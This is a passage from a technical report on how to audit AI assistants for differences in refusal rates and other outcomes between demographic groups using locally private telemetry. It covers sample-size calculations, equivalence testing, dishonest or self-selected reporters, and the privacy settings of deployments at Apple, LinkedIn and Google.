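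A gap can be harmful even when it comes from differences in what the groups ask. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* describes disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. If the assistant is too cautious about medicines, the group that asks about them more often is harmed more. The developer would then need to change how the assistant handles medical questions, rather than how it responds to the group.

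### Comparing like with like

The usual remedy is to compare the groups within each type of request. This tests conditional independence, the hypothesis that the outcome doesn't depend on the group once the type is known. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied this idea to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Mean premiums were $482 a year in zip codes where most residents belonged to minorities and $356 elsewhere. After adjusting for risk and location, every insurer still charged the minority zip codes more, by $34 to $158 a year. The insurance industry had already objected that the data's measure of risk was a poor proxy for each insurer's own. If so, the adjusted gaps are weaker evidence of unequal treatment.

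If the developer can see the request type, the comparison needs only slightly more reports than before. Detecting the biased system's 11-point gap on sensitive requests takes about 11,000 reports per group at ε = 1, even though only a tenth of the second group's reports concern such requests. But the type of a request can be more sensitive than its outcome. If the phone randomises both together, using generalised randomised response with four categories, the same comparison takes about 93,000 reports per group.

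The next table shows how the number of reports needed per group grows with the number of hidden types. It assumes that the types are equally common and that, within every type, the assistant refuses 5% of one group and 6% of the other. The test has a 5% significance level and 80% power, with ε = 1. Ten hidden types give 20 combinations of type and outcome, so the phones use unary encoding.

| Comparison | 2 types | 10 types |
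|---|---|---|
| Type visible, gap averaged over types | 153,000 | 153,000 |
| Type visible, gap in one chosen type | 306,000 | 1.5 million |
| Type hidden, gap averaged over types | 400,000 | 5.5 million |
| Type hidden, gap in one chosen type | 980,000 | 55 million |

Averaging is much cheaper, but as with model versions, it can hide gaps in opposite directions.

When the type is hidden, the developer can't shuffle group labels among reports that show the same type, because some of those reports really concern another type and the mix differs between the groups. In the even-handed example, 46.8% of the first group's "sensitive" reports would show "refused", compared with 45.9% of the second group's. The developer has to correct for the noise first and then use a large-sample threshold.

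Another design needs fewer phones. It assigns each phone a request type in advance and has the phone report on one randomly chosen request of that type. The phone then adds noise only to the outcome, so each type takes 153,000 phones per group. This works if nearly every phone has a request of its assigned type. A phone without one must still send a report, because sending nothing would reveal that its user doesn't make that type of request.

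### What theory says about conditional tests

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that when exact data are split into discrete types, a test can keep its false-alarm rate at α for any sample size and eventually detect any fixed dependence.

Detection is much harder if the developer conditions on a continuous quantity, such as an embedding of the request. An earlier theorem by Shah and Peters shows that a test that controls false alarms uniformly over all distributions with a density has no more power against any alternative than raising alarms at random. Sutherland shows that even if the false-alarm rate only has to settle at or below α for each distribution separately, every test has alternatives that it detects barely more often than chance. The dependence can lie in details of the request too fine for any finite sample to resolve. These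 results concern exact data, and noise can't make the task easier. A developer therefore has to use categories or assume that behaviour changes smoothly between similar requests.

Less is known about private conditional tests. *Differentially Private Conditional Independence Testing* (Kalemaj, Kasiviswanathan and Ramdas, 2023) gives the first private tests with guarantees for a continuous conditioning variable, but they require a trusted party that holds the raw data. Mun and colleagues list optimal conditional tests under privacy as an open problem. *Test without Trust* addresses the related problem of testing whether two fields with k values each are independent when the phone randomises each field separately. Its test needs on the order of k³/(r⁴ρ²) reports, where r is the shrinkage factor for a yes/no report. The factor r is raised to the fourth power because both fields lose signal,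 just as outcomes and hidden group labels do.

### When every part shows parity

Splitting the data can also remove a gap that matters. Charpentier and colleagues construct an example with two institutions. Scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −μ in one group and μ in the other. People with positive scores receive a positive decision. Everyone with a negative score goes to the first institution, and everyone with a positive score goes to the second.

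The first institution rejects everyone and the second accepts everyone, so the groups fare identically within each. Overall, if μ is 0.5, 31% of one group and 69% of the other receive a positive decision. Their experiment with COMPAS scores, divided among five artificial institutions with a selection bias, shows a weaker version of the same effect. The mean scores of African-American and Caucasian defendants differed by 1.64 overall, but by between 0.45 and 1.10 within the institutions.

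For an assistant, the institutions could be countries, apps or request types. Suppose the assistant misunderstands one group's dialect, labels harmless requests as dangerous, and refuses every request it labels dangerous. Comparing refusal rates among requests with the same label would show no gap, because the unequal treatment happens in the labelling. The developer should condition only on features of the request that the system doesn't influence, and report both the overall gap and the adjusted one.

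### Who sends reports

Sharing is usually optional, and those who share may differ from those who don't. Partnership on AI warns that people from at-risk groups may be less likely to volunteer demographic data. It cites US census research in which a citizenship question made people skip more questions and less likely to report Hispanic household members.

If one group shares less often regardless of outcome, the developer gets fewer reports, but they are not biased. Bias arises when the outcome affects sharing differently in the two groups. Suppose the assistant refuses 5% of the first group and 9.5% of the second, and refused users in the second group share half as often as everyone else. The refusal rate among those who share is then 5% in both groups. The same happens if half of the refused users in the second group stop using the assistant before they can report.

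Small differences in users' willingness to share are enough to hide small gaps. With true refusal rates of 5% and 6%, the observed gap disappears if refused users in the second group are 18% less likely to share than others in their group. Collecting more reports reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

Without assumptions about the people who stay silent, the data put only loose bounds on a group's refusal rate. If a share v of the group participates and the refusal rate among participants is p, the rate for the whole group can lie anywhere between vp and vp + 1 − v. With 20% participation and an estimated rate of 5% among participants, the group's rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%. Even at 99% participation, the range is one percentage point wide.

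These worst cases are unlikely, and the developer can make them even less likely. It can ask for consent before users have experienced any outcome, as Apple did when people added an ID to their phone's wallet, though users can still withdraw later. Partnership on AI recommends outreach to communities at risk of being underrepresented. It also argues that local privacy can make people more willing to take part, because they don't have to trust the organisation. A larger ε could therefore reduce the noise but make the sample less representative.

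### Dishonest phones

Some reports may come from phones that don't follow the protocol, for instance because someone wants to cause or prevent an alarm. Local privacy gives such reports more influence on the estimate. An honest report depends only weakly on the true outcome, so the developer has to magnify small differences between reports to estimate the real gap, and this also magnifies the effect of dishonest reports.

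For a yes/no outcome, the developer divides by r when estimating the rate. Suppose the true refusal rate is 6% and 1% of a group's phones always send "refused". The estimated rate rises by 1.5 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 10 points at ε = 0.1. If the same phones followed the protocol but lied about their outcome, the rate would rise by only 0.9 points at either setting.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness affects every protocol with rules fixed in advance. A dishonest share γ of phones can shift an estimated rate by about γ/ε. With k categories, they can shift the distribution by about γ√k/ε in L1 distance, up to a logarithmic factor. Lying about the outcomes shifts the distribution by only about γ. Once γ reaches about ε/√k, no such protocol can guarantee a useful answer. For 100 categories and ε = 1, that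 threshold is about 10% of phones, ignoring constants.

Collecting more reports doesn't help. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, studied the easier task of comparing one group with a known distribution. They showed that the smallest detectable gap is of order

√k/(ε√n) + γ√k/ε,

where n is the number of reports. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. It exceeds the first once more than about √n phones are dishonest, which is roughly 400 phones out of 153,000. For 100 categories, ε = 1 and γ = 1%, the second term is 0.1, as large as the L1 gap in the earlier examples.

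In *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, Chhor and Sentenac (2022) found the same interaction when each user contributes a batch of outcomes. Privacy multiplies the error from dishonest users by about √k/ε, so the combined error is larger than the sum of the errors that privacy and dishonesty each cause alone.

Unary encoding is more vulnerable than these limits require. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) shows that dishonest phones can shift its estimated distribution by an amount of order γk/ε, which is √k times the smallest shift achievable. If one phone in a thousand is dishonest and all the dishonest phones send the same ordinary-looking row of zeros and ones, the estimated shares of 100 categories move by a total of about 0.19 at ε = 1.

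Sun and colleagues propose two defences. The developer can look for reports that resemble each other too closely, which limits the damage without any change to the phones. Alternatively, each phone can prove cryptographically that it followed the protocol. The phone first commits to its outcome and part of the randomness, and the server then supplies the rest, so the phone can't keep redrawing its report to get a particular result. In their tests with two other randomisers, this procedure took less than half a second per phone on average. A phone can still submit a false outcome or withhold a report based on its contents. For unary encoding, selective withholding can shift the distribution by about γ√k/ε, which is a factor of √k less than if phones could send any report.

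The permutation test only accounts for chance, so it doesn't protect against phones that send false reports. If these phones are more common in one group, the groups' reports really do have different distributions.

### What a silent test rules out

A test that raises no alarm may have had too few reports. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. For a yes/no outcome, solving the sample-size formula for the gap gives

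minimum detectable gap = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) · √([q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)]/n₁) / r,

where q₁ and q₂ are again the expected shares of "refused" reports. The table gives the result in percentage points for a two-sided test at the 5% level, when the assistant refuses 5% of one group and a larger share of the other.

| Reports per group | No privacy | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
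| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

A developer with 20,000 reports per group at ε = 1 could write, "We found no significant difference. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 7.8%." Readers would then know that the audit could easily have missed a rise to 6%. The developer should calculate the chance of detection from the planned sample size and a base rate from earlier data, not from the gap the audit found.

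With many categories, the developer also has to say how the gap is distributed. In the earlier example with 100 categories, an audit with 62,000 reports per group could detect an L1 gap of 0.1 confined to two categories but would very likely miss the same gap spread evenly across all 100. The developer should report both results.

With very large samples, almost any real system would fail a test of exact equality. For example, with 500 million reports per group at ε = 1, the minimum detectable gap is about 0.017 percentage points, or fewer than two extra refusals per 10,000 requests.

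### Showing that the gap is small enough

Equivalence testing deals with both problems by reversing the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable gap. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least δ in either direction, and the system passes only if the auditor can reject that hypothesis.

Huang and Hooker use a standard version called TOST (two one-sided tests). At the 5% level, the system passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. It fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range, and otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

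Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, refusal rates are near 5%, and each group sends 400,000 reports at ε = 1. The interval then extends about 0.36 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

| Estimated gap (points) | 90% interval | Test of exact equality | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | No alarm | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Alarm | Pass |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Alarm | Insufficient information |
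| 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Alarm | Fail |

With 20,000 reports per group, the interval would extend 1.6 points on either side of the estimated gap, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be inconclusive.

The number of reports needed for a pass depends on the true gap, so a developer who wants to pass with fewer reports has to narrow that gap. If both refusal rates are 5%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 166,000 reports per group, slightly more than detecting a one-point gap. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula gives too few reports in this case because it considers only one limit of the tolerance range, and here both limits are equally close. If the true gap is half a point, passing takes about 480,000 reports, and if it is 0.8 points, about 3 million.

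The permutation test can't provide the threshold here, because the groups don't have the same distribution when the gap equals δ. The developer can instead use a normal approximation or the wider, more conservative intervals of Waudby-Smith and colleagues.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put the burden of proof on the auditor instead. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, and they certify a violation only if a lower confidence bound for the gap exceeds the tolerance. In the table, the estimate of 0.8 points has a lower bound of 0.4, so it is evidence of a gap but not of a violation. They also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, which allow more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance. The choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed violation is worse. A regulator about to impose a fine has reason to use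 the first kind of test, while a developer looking for problems might prefer the second. Neither kind can show that a system is acceptable, which requires an equivalence test.

The tolerance is a judgement, and the result can depend on which rates it compares. Partnership on AI describes the 80% rule, which US employment practice uses to flag possible disparate impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If an assistant refuses 5% of one group's requests and 9% of another's, the non-refusal rates are 95% and 91%. Their ratio is 0.96, which passes the 80% rule even though the ratio of the refusal rates is 0.56. Huang and Hooker recommend fixing the tolerance and every other design choice before looking at the data.

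Equivalence is harder to show when there are many categories. With 100 categories, an L2 gap below 0.01 guarantees an L1 gap below 0.1. If the groups are identical, a developer using the statistic U can show this with about 3.4 million reports per group at ε = 1. But a system with a true L1 gap of 0.05, confined to two categories, wouldn't pass however many reports the developer collected, because its L2 gap is 0.035, even though its L1 gap is within the tolerance.

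Estimating every category's share avoids this, but takes on the order of k²/(ε²ρ²) reports, √k times as many as detecting an L1 gap of ρ. Some increase is unavoidable even without privacy. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves lower bounds on the number of records needed to tell a small L1 gap from a larger one. Acharya and colleagues give the rate for comparing a group with a known distribution as k/(ρ² log k), whereas testing for exact equality takes √k/ρ².

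These intervals account only for chance. A developer who suspects that up to 0.2% of one group's phones are dishonest should extend the interval by about 0.3 points on each side at ε = 1. In the example with 400,000 reports, an estimated gap of 0.2 points would still pass, but one of 0.5 points no longer would. To allow for selective sharing in a similar way, the developer needs to estimate how much less often refused users share, which the reports can't provide.

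## Do deployed telemetry systems collect enough reports?

The closest real case to a locally private fairness audit is Apple's check on IDs in Wallet, a 2022 feature that stores a driver's licence or state ID on an iPhone. Apple asks users for demographic data, randomises it on the phone, and uses it to check whether approval rates differ between groups. Its public documents don't contain the numbers needed to tell whether it collects enough reports. Other companies have disclosed more about their telemetry settings, and we can compare these with the gaps between groups that researchers have measured in AI systems to see roughly which audits could work.

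### Apple's check on identity verification

To add an ID to Apple Wallet, a user photographs both sides of the card, takes a selfie and may have to smile or turn their head. The state that issued the card decides whether to approve it. At the end of the setup, Apple may ask the user to share demographic data. Apple's support page mentions age range, sex and the apparent skin tone in the selfie. *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, dated December 2025, also lists race or ethnicity, if available, and the state's decision.

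If users agree, Apple collects this information for 90 days after they add the ID. The phone applies differential privacy before sending the data, which carries no name or account. Users can withdraw at any time in the phone's settings. Neither document gives ε, the number of participants or any results.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the missing ε. Suppose the states reject 6% of a group that makes up a tenth of participants, and 5% of everyone else. If each phone randomises the group and the decision together, detecting this gap takes about 12 million participants at ε = 1, 1.8 million at ε = 2 and 190,000 at ε = 4. Dividing the participants among four characteristics (age, sex, race and skin tone) would quadruple these numbers.

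According to PYMNTS's *Apple Launches Digital ID in Wallet*, 12 US states and Puerto Rico supported the feature when Apple added a passport-based version. A few hundred thousand participants seem attainable there, but 12 million do not. Each state also makes its own decisions, so detecting a gap that exists in only one state would require enough participants from that state.

The audit would miss a gap between groups at the selfie stage, because a user who gives up after repeated rejections never reaches the request to share data. It also appears to leave out the passport-based Digital ID. Apple itself decides whether to issue that ID, but its privacy notice describes collecting demographic data only for driver's licences and state IDs.

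Partnership on AI discussed Apple's approach with 38 experts in two workshops. Its full review, *Eyes Off My Data* by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, concludes that the technique can strengthen a fairness assessment by protecting people's data, but is not enough on its own to address algorithmic bias, or even all the risks of collecting demographic data. For example, adding noise doesn't help people whose identity fits none of the available categories.

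The experts approved of Apple's 90-day limit, its opt-in consent and its clear explanation of what users share. But the review states that it was not meant to assess how well the technique worked for Apple, so their approval is not evidence that the audit can detect a gap. Partnership on AI paid for the study itself, but Apple is one of its founding partners and donors, and an Apple employee sat on its board at the time of publication.

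The review also describes ε values of 0 or 1 as highly private, 2 to 10 as somewhat private, and above 10 as offering little or no privacy. Villeneuve and colleagues warn that a small ε can make minorities invisible in the analysis. They advise teams to prioritize the needs of the group most at risk of algorithmic harm, which may mean a larger ε if that group supports it.

A short retention period leaves few members of a small group in the data at any time, but a long one exposes each member to more queries. Apple could ease this trade-off by keeping the noisy totals from earlier periods after deleting the individual reports.

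### LinkedIn's published audit

LinkedIn has published results from a comparable audit, but its users have to trust the company with their data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn compares the performance of its AI systems across racial and ethnic groups. Only about 6% of US members have told LinkedIn their race. For the rest, the company uses surname, location and census tables to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories.

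LinkedIn applies generalised randomised response to the self-reported answers at ε = 4.5, which changes about 5.3% of them. One team holds the resulting probabilities, and another holds the AI system's results. An encrypted computation then produces averages for each group without showing either team the other's individual records. Local differential privacy uses the same randomiser, but LinkedIn applies it to answers it already has, to stop repeated audits from revealing who gave which answer.

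The company rejected two simpler designs. One used only the self-reported answers and corrected for self-selection. It gave the right direction of bias but not a reliable size. The other would have stored a permanent table of randomised labels, linking members to racial categories that were sometimes deliberately false.

The first published audit covered a system that ranks members. The team merged the categories into two to gain statistical power, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other. They found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions. The second audit compared the quality of recommendations for all six categories and also found no significant differences.

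LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, and its second audit used 96% intervals. For two groups with equally wide intervals, this is equivalent to testing their difference at about the 0.4% level. Six groups form 15 pairs, so the chance of any false alarm is at most about 5.5%. The stricter level is a sensible correction for multiple testing, but each comparison needs about 1.8 times as many records as a single test at the 5% level. The audit doesn't report a minimum detectable gap, so readers can't tell how large a disparity it might have missed.

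The second audit also had an unrepresentative sample. Every group's score was below 80% of the average for the system's whole test population. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the audit excluded people outside the US and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be valid for the members the audit included, but it provides little evidence about those it excluded.

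### The settings of earlier local deployments

Google introduced RAPPOR in 2014, and Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes it as one of the first production uses of differential privacy for analytics. Erlingsson and colleagues reported that RAPPOR collected data from about 14 million Chrome users a day. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin described Microsoft's telemetry system, which ran on millions of Windows devices.

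*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, gives the settings that companies have made public. The next table combines values from this list with those for RAPPOR.

| Local deployment | ε | What this ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| RAPPOR, program names on Windows computers | 1.07 | One report |
| RAPPOR, same collection | 4.39 | All reports on one program |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | Six hours |
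| Apple, types of health data used | 2 | One day |
| Apple, popular emojis | 4 | One day |
| Apple, websites that crash or drain the battery | 8 | One day |
| Apple, new words and muted videos | 16 for each | One day |
| Google's Gboard keyboard, new words | 10 | One word |

Apple documents its values per submission and limits the number of submissions per day. Ted multiplied the two to get daily figures. Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports. Users who trust Apple to do this get more protection than these numbers suggest.

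Most of these values are far above 1. At ε = 16, a phone sending a yes/no report sends the wrong answer about once in nine million reports. The budgets also renew daily, so a month of fresh emoji reports could add up to an ε of 120.

These systems also needed less precision than a fairness audit does. A keyboard developer who wants to know which emojis are popular can tolerate an error of one percentage point in the share of a very common emoji. In an audit, that error could be as large as the gap between groups that the developer is looking for.

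*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's locally private method for finding words that people often type but that are missing from the Gboard keyboard's dictionary. The method took weeks to run and often found no new words in languages with few users, according to *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025).

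Google therefore replaced it with trusted hardware. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. It also reduced ε from 10 per device per day to ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week, though users now have to trust the hardware.

RAPPOR is no longer in use either, and Ted lists it as deprecated. Apple still uses local privacy and has extended it to its AI features.

### How companies measure AI use now

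In April 2025, Apple described how it learns which prompts people use for Genmoji, a feature that generates custom emojis. It polls randomly chosen phones to find out whether a particular fragment has appeared in their users' prompts. Each phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Only users who have agreed to share analytics take part.

Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it, but doesn't give ε or the number of phones it asks. If it asked a million phones a yes/no question, the noise in the estimated number of users would have a standard deviation of about 140 at ε = 4 and about 960 at ε = 1. A threshold in the hundreds would therefore be more consistent with ε = 4, or with fewer phones.

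For longer texts such as emails, Apple generates artificial messages and sends their embeddings to participating phones. Each phone finds the artificial message closest to a few of its user's recent emails and reports its choice with noise added, so the noise applies to a category rather than to an embedding. Apple uses the results to improve its models and, in its description of the system, doesn't mention comparing demographic groups.

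Google has chosen trusted hardware for similar tasks. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies the use of Recorder, an app that transcribes and summarises speech on Pixel phones. Consenting users' phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. A language model inside the trusted hardware sorts them into topics, and the system releases only noisy totals. The same method can rate the accuracy of the app's summaries, so a developer could adapt it to compare accuracy across languages.

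The published guarantee for Recorder is ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as a per-user guarantee, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) states that the system currently treats each upload separately. If someone uploads ten transcripts, their combined guarantee could be as weak as ε = 10. The paper also acknowledges that the system doesn't yet protect against side-channel leaks.

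*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reduces this dependence on hardware by combining the hardware with a secure sum, so that no server decrypts an individual record. Each phone has to send only one message, whereas earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. Google plans to use the method for SafetyCore, which supports safety features on Android phones. Gascón and Raykova write that such measurements could reveal hidden bias, for example whether an image classifier is less accurate in the lighting common in some regions.

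| Current system | Where the noise is added | Local privacy? | Published ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IDs in Wallet | On the phone | Yes | None |
| Apple Intelligence | On the phone | Yes | None |
| Gboard, new words | In trusted hardware | No | 1.1 per device per week |
| Recorder | In trusted hardware | No | 1 |
| SafetyCore | To the encrypted total | No | None |
| LinkedIn's race audit | On the company's servers | No | 4.5 |

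### Assistants that run in the cloud

The developer of a cloud assistant usually receives the raw text of every conversation, because its servers need the text to produce an answer. Local privacy is therefore optional. Randomising a report of a refusal protects little if the refusal is also in the server's logs. The developer can instead restrict access to the logs and add noise to the results computed from them. For example, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) uses differentially private clustering and keyword extraction to summarise what people use chatbots for.

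Local privacy is more useful for facts that the server doesn't have, such as a user's race. The phone could randomise only the group label, while the server supplies the exact outcome. For two equally large groups with refusal rates of 5% and 6%, detecting the gap would then take about 76,000 users in total at ε = 1. It would take 305,000 if the server knew the labels and the phones randomised the outcomes. Randomising the label needs fewer users here because real refusals are rare, and randomising outcomes would add many false ones.

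This advantage disappears for small groups. If the smaller group makes up 1% of users, randomised labels require about 35 million users, compared with 7.7 million for randomised outcomes. The developer would also need to keep a randomised label for each account while collecting outcomes. LinkedIn rejected a permanent table of this kind.

Raw text also allows a different kind of audit. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's models respond differently to users with different names. They took the first message of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or a typically male name. Because both names are paired with the same message, differences in what the groups ask can't explain a gap. The researchers can generate as many replies as they need, whereas an audit based on user reports has to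 wait for more users.

This approach tests only the effect of the name. It can't detect whether a model responds worse to one group's writing style or favourite topics, which an audit of real outcomes could reveal.

### How large are the measured gaps?

Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Since this can also happen by chance, they subtracted the rate of reversed cases, where the replies suggest nursing to John and medicine to Mary.

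The resulting rate was below 0.1% for random English prompts. It varied by task and was highest for open-ended ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Harmful stereotypes were generally rarer for race than for gender, but the language model's judgements about race matched those of human raters less closely.

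These rates compare pairs of replies, while a phone can only report on the replies its own user received. For a single yes/no feature, though, the two measures are equivalent. Suppose the model suggests nursing to a share a of women and a share b of men who send the same message. The rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed pairs is

a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b,

which is the difference between the two shares. A net rate of 2% therefore corresponds to a gap of two percentage points if all the stereotypes involve the same feature. If they involve many different features, the gap in any one of them is smaller.

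Refusal rates can differ much more between groups. In the VISTA study, which grouped refusals by the person pictured, Qwen2-VL had a gap of 15.4 percentage points, while four other models had gaps of at most one point.

### Which audits are feasible?

The next table shows how many phones must report in total to detect gaps of these sizes at a 5% significance level with 80% power. It assumes that the developer knows the group labels and that each phone sends one yes/no report. For the gaps of 2 and 0.1 points, it also assumes a feature that occurs in about half of all replies, such as a story having a female main character.

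| Gap | ε = 1, equal groups | ε = 1, group of 1% | ε = 4, equal groups | ε = 4, group of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 points (51% and 35%) | 1,500 | 39,000 | 340 | 9,000 |
| 2 points (51% and 49%) | 92,000 | 2.3 million | 21,000 | 530,000 |
| 1 point (2% and 1%) | 294,000 | 7.5 million | 10,600 | 305,000 |
| 0.1 points (near 50%) | 37 million | 930 million | 8.4 million | 213 million |

Each day, 14 million Chrome users sent RAPPOR reports. That many reports would be enough to detect a gap of one point or more, even at ε = 1 and for a group that makes up only 1% of users. A small pilot study would be enough to detect the largest gap. Any developer with several million consenting users could run this kind of audit, if the group labels are not sensitive.

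Three common complications make an audit **marginal**.

- The outcome may concern only a few users. If one phone in 50 has a request for a story to report on, detecting a two-point gap between equal groups at ε = 1 takes a fleet of about 4.6 million phones. For a group of 1%, it takes about 116 million.
- The group label may be sensitive. For a hidden group of 1% and rates of 5% and 6%, joint randomisation needs about 14 million phones at ε = 4, compared with 1.15 billion at ε = 1.
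- The gap may be very small. At ε = 4, a fleet of 14 million could detect a difference of 0.1 points between two equally large groups, but at ε = 1 it could not.

Almost no one can detect a gap of 0.1 points that affects a small group. For a group of 1%, it would take 930 million phones at ε = 1. That is nearly as many as the billion installations Gboard had passed by 2018, and not all of those users would agree to report. Small differences spread over many categories are just as hard to find. Detecting an L1 gap of 0.01 across 100 equally common categories would take about 620 million phones at ε = 1, even with two equally large groups.

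If a fleet is slightly too small for an audit, each phone can summarise its user's outcomes in a single report, which uses less of the privacy budget than sending a new report every day.

With trusted hardware, much smaller fleets are enough. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's current system can process around 100,000 inputs per batch. If each user contributes one input, a single batch could reveal a difference between refusal rates of 5% and 6% for a group that makes up 10% of users, which takes about 48,000 records. For a group that makes up 1% of users, it would take about 450,000 records, or roughly five batches.
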